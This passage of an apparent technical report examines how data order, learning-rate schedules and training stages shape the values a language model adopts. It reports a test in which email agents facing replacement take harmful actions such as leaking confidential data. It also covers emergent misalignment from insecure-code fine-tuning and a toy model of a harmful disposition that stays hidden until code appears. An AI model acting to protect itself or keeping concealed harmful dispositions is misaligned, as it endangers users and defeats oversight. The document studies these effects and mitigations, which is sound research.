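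The constant-rate runs also had about twice the total learning rate, summed over all steps, because a cosine that falls to zero averages half its peak. In the one-parameter model, 54-step blocks end at +0.25 with a constant rate of 0.01, at +0.11 with a constant rate of 0.005, and at −0.05 with a single linear fall from 0.01. Halving the constant rate therefore removes about half of the difference from the falling schedule. Repeating Chen's experiment at half the constant rate would show whether the same is true of a language model. Chen also notes that AdamW's running averages of past gradients could contribute to the effect, and suggests repeating the runs with a different optimiser.

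Chen also compared 54-step blocks that ended on A with blocks that ended on B, this time at a constant rate. Ending on A raised accuracy under A by 0.415 and lowered accuracy under B by 0.379, whereas the corresponding changes under the cosine schedule were less than 0.09. Chen had to discard the constant-rate comparison because the two groups differed too much in overall ability, so it doesn't count as a successful test of the prediction. But they differed by only 0.036, which can't plausibly explain opposite shifts ten times as large, so the final block probably matters much more at a constant rate.

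### Does the blocked result depend on the schedule?

Fully blocked training gave almost the same share under both schedules, 0.869 and 0.850. Chen concludes that this result, unlike the others, doesn't depend on the schedule, but the comparison doesn't include the schedule most likely to change the result.

This comparison is limited because the blocked runs used a separate cosine schedule for each source, so it compared a constant rate with one that restarted for B. Under both schedules, B received as much training as A, measured by the sum of the learning rates. In the one-parameter model, the same value also wins under both schedules (+0.65 and +0.31), but the other value wins when the rate decays once across both blocks (−0.14).

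Chen tested restarting the schedule on the 27-step blocks by replacing the single 324-step cosine with two 162-step cosines and keeping the examples in the same order. The share under B fell from 0.407 to 0.291, a change of about six contrast floors. This drop was nearly three times the full range of shares across the eight well-mixed arrangements under a cosine.

Chen argues that the restart can't explain why the blocked model favoured B, because the restart moved the model away from B. This doesn't follow, because a restart may act differently when the sources alternate. A and B share the large steps after a restart in alternating training, but B gets all of them in blocked training. In the one-parameter model with 27-step blocks, a restart moves the result from −0.03 to −0.09, towards A. With full separation, it moves the result from −0.14 to +0.31, towards B.

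The simple model doesn't fully explain the restart's effect either. With 54-step blocks it predicts a shift towards B, from −0.05 to +0.07, but B's average share in Chen's runs fell from 0.492 to 0.205. The three restarted runs varied too widely for that fall to be reliable, with shares of 0.024, 0.168 and 0.424, though none exceeded the lowest share without a restart. Chen reasoned that if the effect depended on which source the model had trained on just before the restart, the shares for the two block lengths would move in opposite directions. Both moved towards A, and Chen reports the effect as unexplained.

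The missing case is a blocked run with a single falling schedule. Chen trained such runs but declared them void because the models solved too few problems. Their share under B was 0.509, far below the 0.869 of the two-stage runs, but Chen declines to interpret this figure. For one seed, accuracy under A was 0.215, compared with 0.078 in the two-stage run, and accuracy under B was 0.224, compared with 0.450.

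Accuracy under A wouldn't rise if the model had generally become worse at mathematics. Chen's explanation is that the model trained on B when the learning rate was already low, so it learned less of B and forgot less of A. If so, the schedule that the control was supposed to test partly caused the lower total, and the result was likely to fail a rule requiring equal totals.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. In the second half of a 324-step cosine, the learning rates add up to about 29 steps at the peak rate. They add up to 81 when B has its own cosine and to 162 at a constant rate. In the run that Chen saved every four steps, most of the change from A to B took place between steps 12 and 32, while the rate was still close to its peak. With the equivalent of 29 such steps, a share near one half is plausible. (The calculation treats many small steps as equivalent to fewer large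 ones, which is only approximately true.)

This leaves a narrower claim than Chen's. Blocked training strongly favours the last source when the learning rate stays constant or restarts for that source. Whether it does so under a single falling schedule probably depends on the length of the run. The developer in the earlier example accidentally joins five thousand supporting and five thousand opposing answers on congestion charges without shuffling them. With 16 answers per batch and a single cosine schedule, the second side still receives the equivalent of about 57 peak-rate steps. Chen's model gave 72% of its solved answers under the new convention after 54 steps at a fresh rate. If values behaved like answer conventions, the developer's model would probably still adopt the second side's position, though it might not with a tenth as many answers.

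### Evidence from pretraining

Researchers had already found a similar interaction in pretraining, where data is usually ordered to get more from high-quality text. This evidence concerns general ability, not opposing values. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest estimated quality. At a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text than shuffling. A longer decay or a lower final rate reduced this advantage, eventually making it negligible.

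Their explanation is that the learning rate acts as a weight on each example. Sorting puts the best text at the end, where a standard schedule gives it the least weight. Lowering the rate also reduces the noise from individual batches, so the developer has to balance that benefit against the lost weight on the best text. The best final rate was close to zero for shuffled text and about a third of the peak for sorted text. Someone who compares two orders under a schedule tuned for shuffled data may therefore conclude that order doesn't help, when the sorted data needed a different schedule.

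Luo and colleagues also tried keeping the learning rate constant and averaging the weights of the last six saved models, which reduces noise without shrinking the steps. Sorted text then averaged 50.95 across eight benchmarks, compared with 49.94 for shuffled text. The best conventional run, on shuffled text with a falling rate, scored 50.56. The benchmark results are less consistent than the losses, however, because sorted text still beat shuffled text by 0.6 points under a cosine schedule.

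With conflicting data, averaging saved models might also reduce the influence of the final block, provided the average covers complete cycles of both sources. Averaging only models saved during the last block would do little to reduce that influence. Luo and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their data contained no deliberate conflict.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this more directly by varying when mathematical text appeared in midtraining, while keeping the amount of mathematics and the total training budget fixed. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with general text gave the lowest loss on mathematics. With a constant rate and no other change, it was better to save all the mathematics for the end.

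The same study varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sets of runs, it worked best to keep the rate high after mathematics was introduced and lower it only in the last 10% to 40% of the mathematics period. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports a compatible result from a smaller experiment. Adding more curated text in the final 10% of training worked best when the rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped. Under a cosine schedule, the added text slightly lowered the score, perhaps because the remaining steps were too small for the model to adapt.

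Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested more directly where in training to place a given set of text. For each of several schedules, they trained ten 610-million-parameter models, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the best position for this text was before the drop. Placing it at the end was worse, even though the loss on new text fell quickly there.

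They predict such results partly from how much of each update remains in the final weights. AdamW usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If λ is the strength of the decay and η_i the learning rate at step i, the final weights contain update i with the coefficient

c_i = η_i λ × the product of (1 − η_j λ) over all later steps j.

This has the same form as the weights in the one-parameter example, where the pull of the opposing value takes the place of weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues add a correction for early updates, which lose some of their effect as the model changes.

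The uncorrected formula would poorly predict the outcome of a short fine-tuning run on conflicting data. With weight decay of 0.1 and Chen's peak learning rate of 0.00003, later steps shrink an update by at most about 0.1% over 324 steps. The coefficients are then almost proportional to the learning rate, so the formula would give the two sources equal influence in Chen's two-stage runs. But 87% of the model's solved answers matched B. Training on B erases A in this case, and a formula based only on the schedule and weight decay doesn't include that effect.

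Elgaar and Amiri studied different orderings of the training data for Pythia models, according to Chen. At every model size, they used a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, and they found that the effects of order on training stability had largely disappeared by 410 million parameters. Chen sees this as consistent with decay suppressing order effects, but the support is weak because smaller models showed larger effects under the same kind of schedule. Something other than decay must explain the decline with size, and measuring decay's contribution would require a run with a different schedule.

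### What to fix and report

Before comparing two orders, a developer should give both the same peak learning rate, final rate, schedule shape and restarts. If one order runs as a single job and the other is split into two, the split order will usually get a fresh schedule and a reset optimiser when its second job starts, even if both jobs use the same settings. Adding data or epochs can also change the schedule without warning in trainers that define it over a fixed number of steps.

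The number of epochs can change the direction of the order effect as well as its size. Chen also fine-tuned models on pairs of mathematical topics in both orders, first for one epoch per topic and then for three. The effect of order changed sign in four of the six pairs. Some of these effects were small enough to be noise, but for algebra and combinatorics the measured difference went from +0.078 to −0.062, both larger in magnitude than the contrast floor of 0.019. These topics did not contradict each other, so the result is only indirect evidence about values, but it is still a good reason not to use a short pilot run to choose the order for a longer one.

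Reporting the sum of the learning rates over each source's steps would also help, because it shows whether the schedule put the last source at a disadvantage. With a single cosine schedule over two equal blocks, the first source receives about 82% of the total and the second 18%. Separate schedules with the same peak and length give each source half. The report should also state how long the blocks were and which source came last, since the final block can have a strong effect at a constant rate even when the sums are equal.

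The learning-rate schedule used in pretraining may matter too. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained with a constant rate after warm-up performed better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with decay. Their results concern performance, so they don't show that such models would adopt a new value more readily. But two laboratories could get different results from the same fine-tuning recipe because their starting models were pretrained with different schedules.

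If a developer wants to balance supporting and opposing answers on congestion charges, the safer choice on present evidence is to mix both sides within each batch and let the learning rate fall to zero. If the developer wants the later answers to prevail, the pretraining results suggest keeping the rate high when those answers begin and lowering it near the end. In either case, the developer should train in both orders under the schedule planned for the final run, because a result from one schedule may reverse under another.

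## Placing value training among the stages of training

Developers usually choose the stage in which to teach a value, but rarely where each example falls within a training run. They can use documents in midtraining, demonstrations in SFT, or ranked answers in preference optimisation. The stages almost always come in that order, so most of the evidence about when to teach a value comes from pipelines that nobody has run with the stages reversed. That evidence can show how much a stage changed a model's values, but it is much less informative about whether the stage's position mattered.

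### Values that arrive with the first chat data

Bhatia and colleagues used their stance measure to track Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Each model went straight from pretraining to SFT on one of two datasets, neither meant to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with model-written answers.

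The models soon took on the stances in their data. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. This matches the datasets, since 72% of the WildChat examples on the test topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the neutrality the model learned may therefore have been reluctance to answer.

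The neutral share came close to its peak after 9% of the WildChat run. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at roughly that point, so the change may have been even faster. However, the learning rate was also near its peak then, and the first 9% of the run accounted for about 15% of the summed learning rate. The early change doesn't show that early examples have a special influence, because any other part of WildChat might have had the same effect in that position. The experiment compared datasets and did not test their order.

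### Preference data with and without a disagreement

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two widely used collections of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. For Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat and then UltraFeedback, that is fair for DPO, which raised support for abortion, immigration and climate action by 0.07 or less. But SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, which aren't negligible compared with the 0.38 change that SFT produced on immigration.

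The researchers attribute the small changes to a small value gap in the data, meaning that in most pairs the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in style or tone. Training on which answer is preferred therefore does little to change the model's stance.

For this test, another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supporting answer was always preferred in one set of runs, and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

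| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference optimisation can change a model's values a great deal when the chosen and rejected responses express different values. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favoured and only partly shifts the model towards one it didn't. This fits their results on immigration but not on abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90 and so must have become the model's usual answer.

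Their conclusion that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT also depends on the SFT data. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO with opposing answers preferred raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54. DPO raised them by only 0.26 and 0.31. (The published tables give exactly the same changes for the Llama and Qwen models in this setting, probably because of a copying error, so these figures should count as one model's results.)

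The three algorithms also ran at different learning rates, with DPO at 0.00001, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. These are common settings for each method, so the table is a reasonable guide to what a developer would get from standard recipes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. SimPO moved the model less than DPO did, even though SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves. Its lower learning rate could explain this.

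The results show that later preference training can leave a model's values unchanged or overturn them, depending on the data and settings. But because SFT came first in every run, they don't show that its strong effect on values comes from being first. If a developer ran preference optimisation on the pretrained model and SFT afterwards, SFT might override the preferences just as quickly as it set the values here.

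### How a reference policy anchors a value

Preference optimisation with a reference policy has a built-in dependence on the earlier stage. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy, and r(y) the reward. PPO, as developers apply it to language models, tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

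The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, and β sets how much that departure costs. Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Since Z doesn't depend on the trained model, the best the model can do is to match π*. In short, π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β).

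Suppose answers supporting congestion charges earn a reward 1 higher than answers opposing them, and β is 0.5. The best policy multiplies the odds of support by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4. A model that supported the charges in 10% of its answers after SFT would move to 45%, and one that started at 50% would move to 88%. The gains are similar, at 35 and 38 percentage points, but the first model would still oppose the charges in most of its answers. The DPO results on immigration are similar. Opposition, which was rare after SFT, increased by 0.46, and support increased by 0.53.

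The penalty anchoring the policy to the SFT model is weak when β is small. Bhatia and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for PPO, at which a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a stance by e^20, or nearly half a billion. Even a stance that the SFT model took in 1% of its answers would become almost certain. So the penalty alone probably doesn't explain why PPO barely changed the WildChat models' stances, unless the reward model scored the two stances almost equally.

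A more likely explanation is that the runs ended far from the best policy. PPO learns from answers that the model writes itself. If one answer in a hundred opposes immigration, a batch of 32 includes one only about a quarter of the time, so training has little to reinforce. DPO avoids this problem because every pair includes both stances, even if the model would rarely produce one of them.

With one-sided data, DPO also has no endpoint set by the reference policy. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds for a side by a factor that grows with that side's majority among the pairs, and the factor is infinite if every pair favours the same side. In that case, the reference policy affects how quickly the model shifts to that side, but with enough training the model will shift completely.

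Bhatia and colleagues say that a smaller β in DPO leads to less drift because the model stays closer to the reference policy. A smaller β is usually understood to allow more drift, as they found for PPO. Their claim about DPO could hold in a short run, because the DPO gradient is proportional to β at the first step, so plain gradient descent moves more slowly when β is small. But Adam largely cancels differences in gradient scale, so the remark may be a slip. The check they cite covered one model and three topics. A developer who wants to preserve values learned in SFT would do better to try several settings and measure the stance after each than to lower β on this basis.

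### Gemini and Olmo after SFT

Evidence from production pipelines is mixed on how much the later stages matter. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and trained them on Gemini's usual SFT data. They compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

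The SFT-only models closely matched the production models across the team's safety tests. These covered choices in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task, and how often a model seemed aware of being tested. The team also compared responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. To their surprise, they concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

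The team limits this claim to Gemini and notes that it may not hold for future versions. Other models did much of the scoring, and the team says many of the problems flagged in the user prompts were probably false positives. False positives affect both models, so they can make the two look more alike than they are. The comparison also removes the later stages rather than reordering them. It shows that Gemini's later training changed little on these tests, but not that SFT would have the same influence if it came last, or that its effects would survive different later training.

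A study that ranked the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct found larger changes after SFT. Olmo went through SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on chat instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Its value ranking changed most during the second round of SFT and DPO. The chat data included examples written to teach safety, and the model came to rank safety-related values higher. DPO then lowered them again, and the final model gave them little priority. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that software could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

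The content of each stage explains the difference between the two models better than its position. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers provides little signal about values, so it unsurprisingly left Olmo's ranking almost unchanged. The preference pairs in Olmo's DPO stage evidently did provide such a signal, even though its developers had not set out to make the model less safe. But DPO was also the later of the two stages that changed the ranking most, so its position may have contributed to its effect.

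A stage can also contain strong signals that cancel each other out. When the same researchers gave the Olmo SFT model further SFT on only the safer half of WildChat, it became safer than when they used the whole dataset, despite training on fewer examples. A developer who sees no change in values after a stage therefore can't conclude that its data were neutral, and removing some of the examples later could change the model's values unexpectedly.

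### Documents about values before demonstrations

The same demonstrations can be consistent with several values. A model trained to support congestion charges might learn to favour clean air or any measure that raises money for the city. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on documents beforehand could determine which value it learns from such examples.

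Their demonstrations were conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American things. For each explanation, the researchers wrote a specification stating it, generated documents discussing that specification, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on the documents. They then ran SFT on both copies using the same cheese conversations.

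The model that had trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in unrelated areas, including art, transport and fashion, while the other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that trained on the documents and then on general chat data, without the cheese conversations, showed weaker versions of these values, so the cheese conversations strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to them. The results come from four training seeds.

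This is good evidence that earlier training can affect what a model learns from later training, and it concerns values, not answer conventions. But the two models trained on different documents, so the order of training does not explain the difference between them. The announcement of the method reports no run with the demonstrations first and the documents second. The documents might work equally well as an explanation added after the demonstrations or mixed in with them.

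The cheese conversations also didn't contradict either specification. A harder test would train the model on the documents about affordability and then on demonstrations of a preference for expensive cheese. The early documents might then have little effect, because the demonstrations would no longer be ambiguous about whether to value affordability.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on models acting as a company's email agent. In the test, the model discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to do something harmful to prevent this, such as leaking confidential data. Training on documents that explain how the model should regard its own replacement, and then on demonstrations in ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. SFT alone, on demonstrations that included written reasoning, reduced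 the rates to 48% and 14%.

In a smaller experiment with one seed, models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate of harmful actions. The advantage could disappear with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, since the rates for both versions of Qwen3-32B then approached zero. The documents also added 41 million tokens of relevant text, so these comparisons can't separate the benefit of putting the documents first from the benefit of having them at all.

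The content of the documents also mattered. When the specification consisted only of rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

To isolate the effect of order, a developer could train one model on the documents and then the demonstrations, a second on the demonstrations and then the documents, and a third on both mixed together. All three should finish with the same short run of ordinary chat data. Otherwise the second model would be tested right after training on documents, and might do badly only because it had become less likely to answer questions.

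### A replication and a negative result

That problem came up when Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents describing Gemini as having them, and then trained it on synthetic conversations demonstrating them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in tests unlike the training data, such as long exchanges with a user who becomes increasingly delusional.

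The documents were more effective than SFT alone at teaching the model to state the traits when asked about its principles. But the first models trained on documents could recall the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Evaluating midtraining only by asking a model what it values could therefore be misleading.

The team spent many weeks getting midtraining to work, largely because it kept damaging the model's other abilities. They suspect it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to chat, because the model then had no chat skills for the midtraining documents to erase. This is close to a comparison of stage orders in which training on the documents before SFT worked better than training on them after it. However, the team also changed several other things and didn't test them separately.

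They similarly found that, in SFT, mixing the synthetic conversations with ordinary chat data preserved the model's abilities better than training on the ordinary data first and the synthetic data alone afterwards. Training in sequence was more likely to make the model's behaviour collapse in strange ways. This failure was a loss of general competence, so the advantage of mixing doesn't show which values a model would adopt under either arrangement. The team reports no test with swapped documents, like the one on cheese, and no run in which the trait conversations came before the documents.

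In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. It used about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses either an aligned or a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had created this dataset and found that training on such documents shifted a model's behaviour towards the kind of action they depicted. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on the aligned scenarios and another on the misaligned ones, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

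On multiple-choice questions that resembled the scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order. The difference shrank in tests less similar to the training data. In ordinary chat, the two models that had seen scenarios mostly scored about the same, and each did at least as well as the model that had seen none. On one benchmark that measures concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned scenarios did better than the one trained on aligned scenarios. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores did not differ significantly.

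OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens of documents as Li and colleagues, so quantity alone doesn't explain the weaker effect. The training that followed is a more plausible reason. In the cheese experiment, the later demonstrations let the model apply the value from the documents, whereas OpenAI's model had little chance to apply what it had learned while training on mathematics and coding. The documents also differed, since Li and colleagues' explained reasons for behaviour and OpenAI's told stories about it. If the later training does explain the difference, a developer who teaches a value in midtraining should follow it with demonstrations of that value, and shouldn't count on the value surviving a long stage of unrelated training.

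### Learning two conflicting tasks at different times

The studies so far place value training after most or all of pretraining. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) varied the timing within pretraining, using very small networks trained from scratch. In one experiment, a network had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. Four worked examples before each question showed which rule applied. The tasks conflict because the same string has two possible answers, but the examples resolve the conflict much as Chen's markers did.

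A balanced curriculum used equal numbers of examples from the two tasks throughout training. An imbalanced one began with 90% of its examples from one task and moved gradually to an even split. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to apply both rules to new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one. Most of the other 78 memorised the training data.

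The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task while still doing the other. Networks trained on the balanced curriculum began refusing both tasks, while those trained on the imbalanced curriculum mostly refused only the intended one. The result was the same whichever task had dominated early training.

The difference appears to come from how the networks had learned the tasks. When the researchers disabled the second attention layer in networks from the balanced curriculum, accuracy fell to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last. In the other networks, it fell to 2% on the first symbol but stayed at 99% on the last. Learning the tasks at different times had led these networks to use partly separate components for them, so later training could change one without disturbing the other.

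This experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of order, because the total mix of examples changed too. A steady move from 90% to 50% gives the early task 70% of the examples overall, compared with 50% under the balanced curriculum. The comparison of refusals also involves only the 22 balanced networks that had learned both tasks, and those may be unusual.

A second experiment comes closer. Bruijns and colleagues trained networks on short invented biographies governed by rules, such as one requiring anyone named Bob to be a builder. In the first curriculum, 40% of the sentences broke the rules throughout pretraining. In the second, the proportion rose steadily from 5% to 80%. The researchers describe the total exposure to rule-breaking sentences as equal. A steady rise would average 42.5%, so any difference would have put the second curriculum at a disadvantage by including more of these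 sentences. The researchers then trained all the networks only on sentences that followed the rules.

Afterwards, both groups almost always followed the rules when writing freely. But when a prompt stopped just before a word determined by one of the rules, the networks that had started with mostly rule-following sentences gave less probability to answers that broke it. This is the clearest sign of primacy among the experiments on conflicting data, because the advantage remained after a long period of mostly rule-breaking sentences at the end of pretraining and after fine-tuning that was identical for both groups.

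Mixing conflicting examples may also have a drawback. It kept Chen's pretrained model from favouring the last source, but in these small networks, learning both tasks together made it harder to remove one later. A developer who expects to suppress one of two behaviours might do better to introduce them at different times. This is still a guess for language models, because the copying networks had only about 0.4 million weights outside their embeddings, and the rules of the invented language are much simpler than moral or political values.

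### Easy preferences before hard ones

Another way to order training is to begin with easy examples and move to harder ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies this to safety preferences. An easy preference pair might rank a polite refusal above working instructions for a weapon. A hard pair might rank a helpful answer above a refusal when a chemistry question sounds dangerous but has an innocent purpose. The hard pairs don't contradict the easy ones, but they favour the opposite behaviour on similar-looking prompts, so a model that learns a crude rule from the easy pairs will get them wrong.

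DPO already does some of this sorting. It gives each pair a weight of σ(−m), where σ is the logistic function and m measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer than the reference policy does. At the start, m is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As the model learns a pair, m rises, and when it reaches 2 the weight has dropped to 0.12. So even when the data is shuffled, easy pairs lose influence as the model learns them, while hard pairs keep theirs.

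An explicit curriculum adds to this, but a falling learning rate can work against it. If the borderline cases come last, the model takes its smallest steps on the examples that teach it where refusal should stop. It might then refuse too much because it never properly learned the exceptions. A developer who sees this over-refusal should raise the final learning rate before giving up on the curriculum.

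When a curriculum runs as several separate stages, the reference policy can change between them. In the earlier example, the stance starts at 10%, with a reward advantage of 1 and β of 0.5. If the reference policy stays fixed, a second stage with the same reward has the same optimal policy as the first, so the stance stays at 45%. If the second stage uses the first stage's model as its new reference, the odds are multiplied again and the stance rises to 86%. A staged curriculum could therefore beat a single shuffled run just because updating the reference policy halfway through let the model move further from its starting point. To attribute the improvement to the order, a developer would need to run the same stages from hard to easy, and again with shuffled pairs, updating the reference policy at the same points.

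### When early training limits later learning

Very heavy training on early data can also leave a model less able to learn from later data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent far more than usual on its first small batch of experience and then continued normally. The agent failed to recover, even though the data it went on to collect were good enough for a fresh agent to learn from.

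For a language model, the comparable mistake would be to train for hundreds of epochs on a few supporting answers about congestion charges before introducing the opposing ones. Chen's blocked runs showed no primacy effect, but they started from a pretrained model and repeated the data only a few times, so they don't rule out primacy after many more repetitions.

Model size may also matter, since the effects of order on training stability faded in the larger Pythia models that Elgaar and Amiri studied. A large model could still train smoothly under every order and learn different values from each. But strong primacy in a tiny network is only weak evidence that a model with billions of parameters would show it too. Repeating the invented-language experiment at several model sizes, with the same two curricula and the same final fine-tuning, would show whether the early advantage shrinks as models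 grow.

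## Whether a later value erases an earlier one

Suppose a developer trains a model to support congestion charges, then trains it to oppose them, and the finished model opposes every charge it is asked about. The second value may have replaced the first or only suppressed it. A suppressed value is still encoded in the weights and could return under a particular prompt or after a little more training. The difference matters most when the later training was meant to correct harmful earlier training.

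The natural test for erasure is to compare the model with one that never learned the first value. If a model trained on supporting and then opposing answers is indistinguishable from one trained only on the opposing answers, the later training has erased the earlier value. If the two models are only known to give the same answers to a few direct questions, the evidence for erasure is much weaker.

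Unfamiliar prompts, such as questions about parking fees, show whether the old value persists in areas the later answers didn't cover. Prompts that imitate the style or format of the supporting answers show whether cues can bring it back. The developer can also train both models on supporting answers and count the steps each takes to reach an even split. If the model that once supported the charges gets there in 20 steps and the other needs 60, the first round of training had a lasting effect, even if the two models gave identical answers beforehand.

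Finally, the developer can look for traces of the earlier value in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, can detect differences that never appear in the model's answers. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information.

### What remained of the first convention in Chen's runs

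When Chen's model switched from convention A (the correct answer) to convention B (the correct answer plus one), its problem-solving ability dipped in the first four steps and had largely recovered before most of the switch took place. If the model had needed to unlearn its way of solving problems and learn another, its ability should have dipped while the convention was changing.

The finished models gave a similar result. Across 600 cases (200 problems for each of three seeds), the blocked model alone solved 44 and the shuffled model alone solved 51, so the two differed mainly in the convention they used. But both models had trained on A, so this comparison can't show whether A still had any influence.

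The models trained on one source are a better reference for judging whether the later value erased the earlier one. The blocked model gave A's answer about as rarely as a model trained only on B, but even this comparison is hard to interpret because A's convention is also the one the model learned in pretraining.

The reversed run avoids that problem because nothing in pretraining teaches a model to add one to its answers. Chen's model gave plus-one answers on 42% of attempts after training on B, and on just under 2% after further training on A, about the same rate as a model that had never seen a plus-one example. The scoring drift in that run could hide a remaining effect of a few percentage points, but not a larger one.

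The first convention appears to be gone on ordinary prompts. Suppression could produce the same result, because these prompts contained no cue for the earlier convention. A relearning test would be more informative and take little compute. The experimenter would train the reversed model on B again and check whether the plus-one answers return in fewer steps than they originally took to learn.

### A two-weight model of suppression

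The one-weight models in earlier sections can't represent suppression, because a single weight has nowhere to keep the earlier lesson. Two weights are enough. Let c be 1 if a prompt contains code and 0 if it doesn't, and let the model's behaviour be

z = u + vc,

where −1 is good behaviour and +1 is harmful. The weight u is a general disposition, and v is an adjustment for prompts with code. The model starts with u = −1 and v = 0, so it behaves well everywhere.

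Training uses gradient descent on the squared distance between z and a target, which is +1 for harmful examples and −1 for good ones. An example with code changes u and v by equal amounts, whereas an example without code changes only u. If each stage of training continues until the model fits its data, the results are:

| Training | z without code | z with code |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful code | 0 | +1 |
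| Harmful code, then good chat | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful code, then good code | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful code mixed with good chat | −1 | +1 |

Training on harmful code also makes behaviour worse on prompts without code, because it changes the model's general disposition, u, as well as its code-specific adjustment, v. Later training on good chat restores u but leaves v unchanged, so the model looks corrected until a prompt contains code. Later training on good code reverses both changes. When harmful code and good chat are mixed in training, the model fits both by learning to be harmful only where there is code.

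The third and fifth rows of results use the same two sources, so the difference between them comes from the order of training. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would miss this difference, since both models score −1 on those prompts. Real models have many more ways to separate contexts and rarely train until they fit their data exactly, so the table is only a guide to what to look for.

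### Correcting a model with a few good examples

The best evidence on correction comes from studies of emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is more like a value than an answer convention is, because it affects answers on many unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then continued training on either secure code or correct health advice. They tested the resulting models on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to programming.

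Both corrections worked quickly. After about 140 examples (35 steps of four), secure code had reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer, and health advice had reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

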